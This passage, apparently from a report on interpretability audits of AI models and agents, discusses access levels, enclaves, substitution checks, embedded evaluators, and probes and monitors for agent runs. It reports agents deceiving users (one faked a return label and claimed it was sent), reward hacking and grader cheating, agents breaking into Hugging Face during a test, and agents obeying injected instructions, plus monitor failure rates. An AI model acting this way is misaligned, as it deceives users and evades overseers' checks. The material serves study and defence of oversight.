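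Goodfire's Ember offered a narrower service, a hosted feature API. Users sent text to an open-weight Llama model, saw which labelled features were active, and could turn features up or down. The developer of a closed model could offer the same service without returning any activations. A reply listing 20 features for one token, with six bytes for each feature's number and strength, would take 120 bytes, compared with 8,192 bytes for an activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each.

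However, users can ask only about features the provider has chosen to include, and Goodfire had left out many related to harmful content. A public steering control could also help people suppress a model's refusals. Ember showed that such an interface can work, but it couldn't show that one protects a secret model. Goodfire had deprecated the API by February 2026.

Secure enclaves, the fifth option, prevent the investigator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the prompts. An enclave is a part of a computer that hides its contents from everyone, including the computer's owner. The developer loads the weights, the investigator loads the test, and the enclave releases only the output they agreed on. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with PySyft, a framework from the organisation OpenMined. According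 to Brundage and colleagues, the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations. An enclave also doesn't protect the weights if the agreed output is a set of activations that reveals information about them.

### How much access does an audit need?

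Developers could share less if investigators knew which internal data helped with an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each auditor could access, how many queries the auditor received and how many parameters it had. The lowest level of access included only the model's output. Higher levels added its scores or log-probabilities, then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

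Access to internals hardly helped in a fairness audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, and the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can measure directly.

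Internals mattered more for detecting lies. The researchers used replies from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, some of which were instructed to deceive. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the auditor could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text or log-probabilities, no hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

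A hundred replies with one hidden layer were thus slightly more useful than 3,000 without any. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although one model, Mistral, kept benefiting from them. Goyal and colleagues describe this as an exchange rate between resources, which auditors and companies can negotiate over. If a company refuses to show a model's internals, auditors can partly compensate with more queries.

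The auditor also needed very little data from the hidden layer. For each reply, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens and compressed the result to 256 numbers. For 3,000 replies, that is 768,000 numbers, about as many as one layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces for 94 tokens. A developer could release summaries like these with much less risk than if it released raw activations.

The results were far worse for kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one set, in which models gave different answers under pressure from a harmful request, the AUROC was close to chance for Llama and Mistral. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor learned details specific to the old ones. One layer can be enough for a known target with good labels. The study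 did not test SAEs or steering, and it provides little evidence about how much access an investigator needs to discover a concept that no one has thought to label.

### Do the activations come from the deployed model?

Even generous access is of little use if the data supplied are wrong. A developer could, deliberately or by accident, supply activations from a safer model than the one it sells, or from a different prompt. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to compressed or weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators.

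Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect one kind of deception. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and sometimes replaced a classifier's true response to a query with its response to another input, chosen to reverse the prediction with similar confidence. An auditor that saw only the prediction scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost. With access to all of these, auditors averaged only about 0.69, though this average includes auditors with very few queries or parameters.

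The experiment suggests that investigators who suspect substitution should ask for activations from early layers as well as late ones. But its classifiers took just five numbers as input, and it covers only a developer who substitutes the input. If the developer instead ran the requested input through a different model, the activations would still be consistent with the prompt.

Investigators can partly check the activations by comparing them with the public product's answers. Suppose a developer supplies the last-layer activation for a yes-or-no question, along with the output weights for the two answers. The investigator can calculate the log-odds of "yes" using the dot product explained earlier. If they come to 1.39, the model should choose "yes" 80% of the time. If the investigator asks the commercial product the same question 100 times and gets "yes" only 60 times, the log-odds are about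 0.41. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so the activation doesn't match the product's answers, though the cause could be a different system prompt rather than a different model. This check tests only the last layer, and it is hard to apply to reasoning models because their reasoning changes from sample to sample.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger checks at higher levels of assurance. For moderate assurance, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to compare the audited model with the deployed one. An early tool called stampr-AI monitors APIs for changes in such signatures. Comparing signatures can reveal a careless substitution, but a developer who knew the test might train another model to pass it.

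The strongest check is hardware attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographically signed evidence of its identity and configuration. If that evidence included a digital fingerprint of the weights, an investigator could check whether the inspection server's fingerprint matched those of the servers that handle customers' requests. All of these servers would need suitable chips, and the investigator would need to know that none had been left out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level of assurance was not yet feasible and might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an investigator can rule out some forms of substitution but still has to partly trust the developer.

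### What the rules say about internals

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and must give those evaluators "appropriate" access. The code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't specify what appropriate access to a model means. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, the code allows signatories to offer activations but doesn't require it. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code by January 2026.

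Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, as a proposal to require audits of frontier AI companies. Requiring an audit doesn't in itself entitle the auditor to read a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

### What companies had granted by late 2026

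According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely if ever received model internals at the start of 2026. The deepest access went to the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and, through pilots, METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. Even they were limited to API-level testing, versions of models with fewer safeguards, some written reasoning and some confidential information. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

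In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, frontier companies promised outsiders much more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records their commitment to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

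More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Reuters reported on 13 October in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had already sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

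Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic uses outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine the confidential evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Employee-like access could in principle include activations, but the announcement describes deep access to information only in general terms.

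OpenAI set out narrower terms for its pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

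The pilot has four participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

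Goodfire's assignment is the closest to concept-based interpretability. Its researchers, who are outside OpenAI, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's closed models to monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

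The terms for Apollo's reports limit what the public may learn from such work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. If an activation were the key evidence for a finding, readers might therefore see Apollo's conclusion and its account of what was missing, but not the activation.

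## What changes when the model acts over many steps?

Most interpretability methods explain one prediction. An agent makes a long series of predictions, and each action changes the input to the next prediction, so explaining any single prediction may not explain the whole run.

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. At step 12, the agent reads in a file that a folder, archive-2, will be unused once a migration finishes. It writes "archive-2 is unused" in its notes. At step 300, before the migration has finished, it reads the notes and deletes the folder, and the company loses data.

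### State outside the model

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats an agent's action at step $t$ as depending on the whole history available to it:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $o_0$ is the initial input, such as the user's request. The later $o$ terms are observations, such as tool results, and the $a$ terms are the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the example, the agent writes the note as part of $a_{12}$, and the note becomes part of an observation almost 300 steps later.

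The agent went wrong at step 12, when it left the migration out of its note, so an explanation of the deletion at step 300 alone could be accurate and still miss the mistake. SAE features for unused files might be active just before the deletion, and suppressing them might prevent it. That would be good evidence that the agent deleted the folder because it represented the folder as unused, but it wouldn't reveal the earlier omission.

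Between those steps, the crucial information may not be in any activation. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and its context, the text it receives as input. If the program running the model removes old messages to save space, the note exists only on disk until the agent opens it again. A probe at step 150 might detect no sign of archive-2, even though the note had already made the deletion likely. Other parts of an agent's state may be stored in a database, a browser session or another agent's memory.

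Investigators therefore need a log of the run as well as activations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a format in which each step contains one model call, with its reasoning, message and tool calls, and the observations that followed. Such a log would include the agent's note but might not include the migration's progress or changes other people made to the files. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists tracing information through tools and accounting for whole trajectories among the main gaps in current methods.

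### Attribution compared with reading the trace

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining why agents fail. Attribution scores how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, while trace-based explanation involves searching the agent's log for particular kinds of mistake. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench, and one built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each log without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked which of six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools, the agent had broken.

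On TAU-bench, failure was most closely linked to losing track of the state of the task. GPT-5 found this mistake in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the mistake succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The archive-2 case would count as this mistake, because the agent's notes didn't match the real state of the folder. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 found poor tool choices in 48% of failed runs and no successful ones, but this is very weak evidence because only two runs succeeded.

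Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution by training a classifier to predict success on TAU-bench from the six yes-or-no marks. They then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to measure how much each mark contributed to the predictions. The mark for following the user's intent contributed most, and the mark for state tracking came second. They conclude that attribution can summarise what is associated with failure across many runs but can't reliably locate the mistake in a single run.

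That conclusion is partly built into the test. The marks contain no step numbers, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. SHAP also never received the agents' text or the models' activations, so the study doesn't show how well attribution would explain a single tool call. The sample is also small. The state-tracking percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for one requirement, but the researchers tested six, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

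Still, reading the log is a sensible first step. It takes much less work than analysing activations, and in the archive-2 case an investigator could use it to trace the deletion directly to the note.

### Which step, and which token?

A run of 50,000 tokens through a model with 80 layers produces four million activations. If an SAE for each layer has 50 to 100 active features per token, as in *Qwen-Scope*, the run produces 200 to 400 million feature activations, so investigators have to choose which ones to examine.

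Investigators can start with the harmful action and work backwards. The deletion came after the agent read the note, so they can next examine the steps where it wrote the note and where it read the original file. If the connection is less obvious, they can measure how much each part of the history contributed to the action by removing that part.

Suppose the log-odds of deleting the folder rather than asking the user first are 3 at step 300. Removing the note lowers them to −1, so the note's attribution is 4. Removing the original file from the context but keeping the note might leave the log-odds at 3. The file would then have an attribution of zero, even though the agent wrote the note because of it. This test measures only the file's direct effect on step 300. To include its effect through the note, investigators have to change the file at step 12 and let the agent continue from there.

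They also have to choose which token to examine within each step. The model is about to choose a tool at the last token before a tool call, and it is choosing what to delete at the tokens before the folder's name. It may also have decided earlier, while reading the note or writing its reasoning. After the model has written "delete", features active on that word may reflect only the word itself.

### From token scores to a claim about an action

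A probe or SAE feature gives a score for each token, but an investigator usually wants to make a claim about an action, such as "the agent deleted the folder while doubting that it was unused". Combining many token scores into one is called pooling, and the choice of pooling method can change the conclusion.

Suppose a feature for doubt scores 10 on one token and zero on all the others. The table shows three ways of pooling the scores.

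| Length of text | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 10 | 1 |

The mean score shrinks as the text gets longer, even though the evidence of doubt is the same. The maximum score doesn't shrink, but in a longer text an irrelevant token is more likely to score highly by chance. Averaging over short windows is a compromise that gives less weight to isolated spikes.

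Even a well-pooled score may not predict an agent's next action. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on different mixtures of reward-hacking and harmless examples, then had them play a text-based game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A classifier based on SAE features scored each token of the agent's reasoning for reward hacking. The researchers summarised each step's scores using the mean, the last token, the final 20% of tokens and the trend, and used these summaries to try to predict whether the next action would be bad.

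For agents built on Qwen, flagging the riskiest 20% of steps by these scores caught 20% of bad actions in general, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the step number and the previous action, raised this to 31%. The scores were much better at predicting explicit cheating, catching 68% of it on their own, but adding the extra information lowered this to 60%.

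The Qwen model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, but a model trained on a mixture cheated more. Wilhelm and Kao suggest that the score reflects a tendency to cheat, which may lead to cheating only in some situations. Similarly, a feature for deletion could be active because the agent is about to delete a folder, or because it has just read a warning not to delete it.

### False alarms over a whole run

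Running a monitor at every step creates a further problem. If it raises a false alarm at each harmless step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.001%.

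Steps in a real run aren't independent, since one strange tool result can stay in the context and affect hundreds of later scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that without assuming independence, we know only that the rate per run lies between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 100%. In this example, that range is 0.1% to 100%, so a developer has to measure the rate on whole runs.

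In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied dishonest reports by giving agents everyday tasks under pressure, such as a conflicting order from a supposed authority. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

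The researchers passed recorded runs through an open reader model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. They scored each run by the highest probe score on any token the agent had written. On runs by Google's Gemini, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how many of the 37 runs with false claims the probe detected at different thresholds. The last column is calculated for a run of 16 turns, the average across the models tested, and assumes that turns are independent.

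| False alarms per harmless turn | Runs with false claims detected | False alarms per harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

To catch every false claim, a user of this probe might have to accept false alarms on more than half of honest runs. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over every threshold, including many that would produce far too many alarms.

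Gao found a more extreme case in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain instructions that the agent shouldn't follow. A probe on a Qwen agent's mean activations had an AUROC of 0.92. But with its threshold set to give false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Another probe had a threshold meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate, but its rate on the test cases was 19%.

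Setting a reliable threshold also takes more data than many agent benchmarks contain. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless runs. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is 5%, the chance that all $m$ runs stay below it is $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 runs. A limit of 1% requires 299 runs, and 0.1% requires 2,995. These figures assume independent runs, so repeated attempts at one task or steps from one trajectory can't be counted as separate runs.

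Probes can still be useful despite these results. In a test on single requests rather than agents, Gao found that adding activations to a text classifier raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, at a threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5%. But we can't tell from a probe's AUROC on individual examples whether it would raise more alarms on an agent than people could investigate.

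### Long contexts full of tool output

An agent's context grows because the surrounding program adds tool results to it. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. In a typical successful run, the agent's context grew from about 1,000 tokens at the start to about 20,000 by turn 60. It exceeded 100,000 tokens in some runs that reached the 250-turn limit.

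SAEs are usually trained on text that is much shorter than agents' logs and has a different format. Wang and colleagues trained their GPT-4o SAE using the base model and passages of up to 1,024 tokens from pre-training documents, then applied it to conversations with later versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for instruction-following Qwen models, but even those were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. An SAE trained on such text may lack features for situations common in agents' logs, such as a tool returning an old version of a file. It may also reconstruct activations less accurately on error messages and long lists of files.

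Length may affect some layers more than others. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that as reasoning problems got longer, activations became sparser at the last layer but stayed relatively stable at middle layers. This is mildly encouraging for SAEs on middle layers, but the experiment didn't test whether features kept their meanings. Researchers can check this by measuring reconstruction error at different points in long runs and relabelling features on agents' logs. Yan and colleagues, who analysed the Diplomacy agents in short windows, list SAEs with longer contexts as future work.

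The best evidence on long inputs comes from probes in a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on short requests and on requests placed among large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

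| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

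The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averaged over every token. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but it has a similar problem. After a small network has transformed the activation at token $j$ into $y_j$, each part of the probe, called a head, computes

$$A = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned list $v$ gives each token a score, and the learned list $q$ determines that score's weight in the average. If one important token has 150 times the weight of each other token, it has 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.15% in a text of 100,000.

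Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies. A MultiMax probe takes each head's highest score instead of an average, so it missed almost no long attacks but gave many more false alarms. The rolling-means probe computes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest, which kept both kinds of error low. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with language models, also found probe designs that generalized well from short inputs to long ones.

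Training an attention probe on long inputs worked too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. The new designs had similar overall error rates without this expense.

Another remedy is a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower measured error than using Flash for everything, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

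This is strong evidence that probes can work in a commercial model, but the task was narrower than monitoring an agent. The probes classified inputs and didn't examine the model's output or try to flag a run partway through. They also did worse on conversations that became harmful over several turns. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of these, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Detecting that an agent is misusing an old note could be harder still, because both the note and the action may look harmless on their own.

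### Subagents with different dictionaries

Some agents delegate parts of a task to subagents built on other models. In the archive-2 example, a small model might read the file and send a summary to a larger model that manages the folders. An investigator would then need to trace the same idea through both models' activations.

Each model needs its own SAE, and the dictionaries don't match. In *Qwen-Scope*, the SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B take activations of 2,048 numbers and have about 32,000 features, while those for Qwen3.5-27B take 5,120 numbers and have about 80,000 features. Feature 500 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in the other, and even two features labeled "unused file" may respond to different things.

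When a small model works as a subagent for a larger one, the larger model receives its summary, not its activations. Investigators can therefore explain separately how the small model wrote the summary and how the large model used it. Following the text this way is usually simpler than mapping one model's activations to the other's, because such maps don't transfer every feature reliably. Investigators can also train a probe on each model with the same labelled examples, as long as they set a separate threshold for each. A single reader model could tag both models' logs, but only for what the text contains.

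If the subagent is another company's closed model, its messages may be the only evidence available. Some studies avoid this problem by excluding runs with subagents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, for example, discards trajectories with several agents or branches.

### The cost of storing and reading activations

Storing every activation from a long run takes a lot of space. For 50,000 tokens, 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, the total is

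$$50{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 66 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 66 gigabytes. A thousand such runs would take 66 terabytes. Keeping one layer reduces the total for a run to 0.8 gigabytes, and the text itself takes only a few hundred kilobytes.

A developer can often store just the text and recompute the activations later, because the same weights and input give the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. To do this, the developer must save the exact input to every model call, including hidden instructions and any summaries that replaced older messages, and keep the weights of the model version that produced the run.

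Reading features while the agent works takes extra computation. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The encoder of an SAE that reads activations of 8,192 numbers and has 262,144 features contains about 2.1 billion weights, so it needs about 4.3 billion operations per token.

| What runs on every token | Share of the model's own computation |
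|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | About 0.00001% |
| SAE encoder with 262,144 features on one layer | About 3% |
| The same size of encoder on all 80 layers | About 245% |

These estimates leave out the compute for attention over long contexts, which would make the extra share smaller, and the time needed to move the encoder's weights through memory. But a full set of SAEs takes so much more compute than a probe that a developer might reasonably use probes all the time and save SAEs for runs that need investigation.

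Attention probes also take little memory during a run. Their formula seems to require every earlier token, but Kramár and colleagues show that each head can keep a running average:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $v_{n+1}$ is the new token's score and $\beta_{n+1}$ is its share of the total weight so far. If the earlier tokens have a total weight of 3 and the new one has a weight of 1, the average moves a quarter of the way towards the new score. The probe can then discard the activation.

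Copying activations out of the model needn't slow it down much either. Gao copied activations from one layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and found no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together. Running the probe would add a little more. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that runs probes inside vLLM, a program that companies use to serve language models to many users at once. The software can check each token before the model continues, or run the probe separately so the user doesn't have to wait. For an agent that deletes files, only the first option can guarantee that an alarm arrives before the deletion.

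### Replaying a run when the environment has changed

Recomputing the activations from the recorded text can show which features were active when the agent wrote its note, but finding out whether one of them caused the deletion requires an intervention.

Testing one step is fairly easy. Researchers with access to the model's internals can restore the input to step 300, suppress a feature and check whether the agent still chooses to delete the folder, without carrying out the deletion. They can also change the note in that input to "archive-2 will be unused after the migration". A customer could make the same text edit with a closed model if the interface let them supply the whole history.

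Changing step 12 is harder. If suppressing a feature makes the agent write a different note, it may then open different files and run different commands. The recorded tool results won't match these new actions, so the investigators need a working copy of the environment as it was at step 12, including the files, databases and permissions. In the original environment, the folder is gone and the migration may have finished. Websites and other people's messages may be impossible to restore.

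The new run may also never reach the event the investigators want to study. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had made a deceptive report after receiving an official-looking notice at the start. They reran the tasks with the notice scheduled for later turns. When they scheduled it for turn 15, it arrived in only nine runs, because the agent had often finished by then. Six of the turn-15 runs still contained deceptive reports, but in four of those the notice had never arrived, so it couldn't have caused them.

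Runs also differ by chance, because agents usually generate text partly at random. Gao ran the same AgentDojo cases up to ten times each, and in 31 of 82 cases the agent followed the forbidden instructions in some attempts but not in others. A single rerun in which the agent leaves the folder alone therefore proves very little.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 60% of ordinary reruns and 40% of reruns with a feature suppressed. Investigators would need about 97 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 50,000 tokens per run, testing one feature at one step would take nearly ten million tokens. They would also need control runs with random directions suppressed.

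Researchers can avoid most of this expense by testing a single decision with a fixed history, as they do in experiments on whether an agent calls a tool.

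## Do internal features determine when an agent uses a tool?

The decision to call a tool is one of the easiest parts of an agent's behaviour to study using the model's internals. Many models open a tool call with a special token that tells the surrounding program to run a tool instead of showing text to the user. When a Qwen3 model answers without reasoning first, this token is the first in its reply if it has decided to call a tool. Researchers can therefore measure the decision from the model's prediction at that one position, without running the tool.

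A property inside the model can relate to the decision to use a tool in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. The property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It predicts the action if it indicates what the model will do next. It causes the action if changing it, without changing the prompt, changes what the model does. For example, a model might represent that a question is easy enough to answer directly and still search the web. The ease of the question would be decodable, but it wouldn't predict the search.

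### Changing one verb

An agent's prompt is hard to experiment on because the user's request sits among hundreds of tokens of prompt scaffold. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that on coding tasks they could change whether the model called a tool by changing a single verb. Qwen3-8B, given a tool for writing files, called it when told to "save" a function in solve.py, but replied in text when they changed only "save" to "explore".

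They built 500 such pairs from five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They used 300 pairs to look for the mechanism and held out 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the verb had the expected effect, so the perfect scores below come from a selected set.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the decision forms. They ran the model on an analysis prompt, replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the matching execution prompt, and let the later layers continue. In the early layers, patching at the verb led the model to call a tool. In later layers, patching had this effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the start of its reply. At layer 24 of 36, replacing that one activation made the model start a tool call on every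 held-out analysis prompt.

A patched activation also carries details of the particular task. To isolate what the pairs had in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the differences:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{execution}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at layer 24 and the last token of prompt $i$, and $\mu$ is the tool-call vector. Adding $\mu$ on held-out analysis prompts raised the share of responses that began with a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on execution prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. The marker's average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the logit by 7.39 and subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48, both slightly more than the gap.

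In the same model, the kind of verb in a request was decodable about 20 layers before it determined whether the model called a tool. A probe at the last token could distinguish the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.9 at layer 1. But the activations hardly differed along the tool-call vector in the first 15 layers, and most of the difference appeared in layers 20 to 23. In a separate control, Gong and colleagues estimated a new vector at each of several layers. Subtracting it at layer 22 left 45.7% of the calls in place, while subtracting it at layer 24 left none.

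That control also included random vectors of the same length. Adding one at layer 24 produced tool calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, but almost none at the neighbouring layers. Some of these decisions must have been close enough for a random vector to change them.

### In longer conversations

To test whether the vector works beyond the short coding requests it came from, Gong and colleagues applied it, without re-estimating it, to τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. The conversations were between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens long, and the agent had 16 to 43 tools. In Qwen3-8B, removing the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that the model would have made. Adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns that would have begun with text. With a random vector of the same length, the figures were 1.5% and 0%.

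They repeated the whole procedure on six more open-weight models, each with its own vector. Random vectors induced no tool calls in any of them.

| Model | Calls suppressed by removal | Calls suppressed by a random vector | Calls induced by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
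| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

This is good causal evidence, because none of the requests, tools or histories were used to derive the Qwen3-8B vector. But the result is much less clear-cut than the coding result. Qwen3-8B still made nearly two thirds of its calls after the removal, so something else in the activation must have supported them. Adding the Qwen3.5-4B vector rarely induced a call, even though it came from τ²-Bench's own telecom conversations, which should have given it an advantage.

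The vector also worked on requests that imply a need for a tool without naming an action, such as remarks beginning "I haven't gotten to". Removing it stopped 93.1% of Qwen3-8B's calls on these requests. Removing it at 1.5 times the strength stopped all of them, while a random vector stopped 16.2%. But in Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at that strength stopped 73.8% of calls, so a strong change in almost any direction can disrupt a call.

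All these figures are based only on the first token of the reply. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the induced calls used a suitable tool, had valid arguments or helped finish the task.

### A default to call

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt scaffold makes calling a tool the default and that analysis verbs suppress it. This mostly explains when the model acts, rather than execution verbs creating a signal to act.

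The study divided the scaffold into role instructions, a description of the available tool, and a template for formatting calls. It then removed parts of the scaffold and measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its reply with a tool call. "Neutral" requests used the verbs consider, handle, take, use and process.

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
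| Without the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
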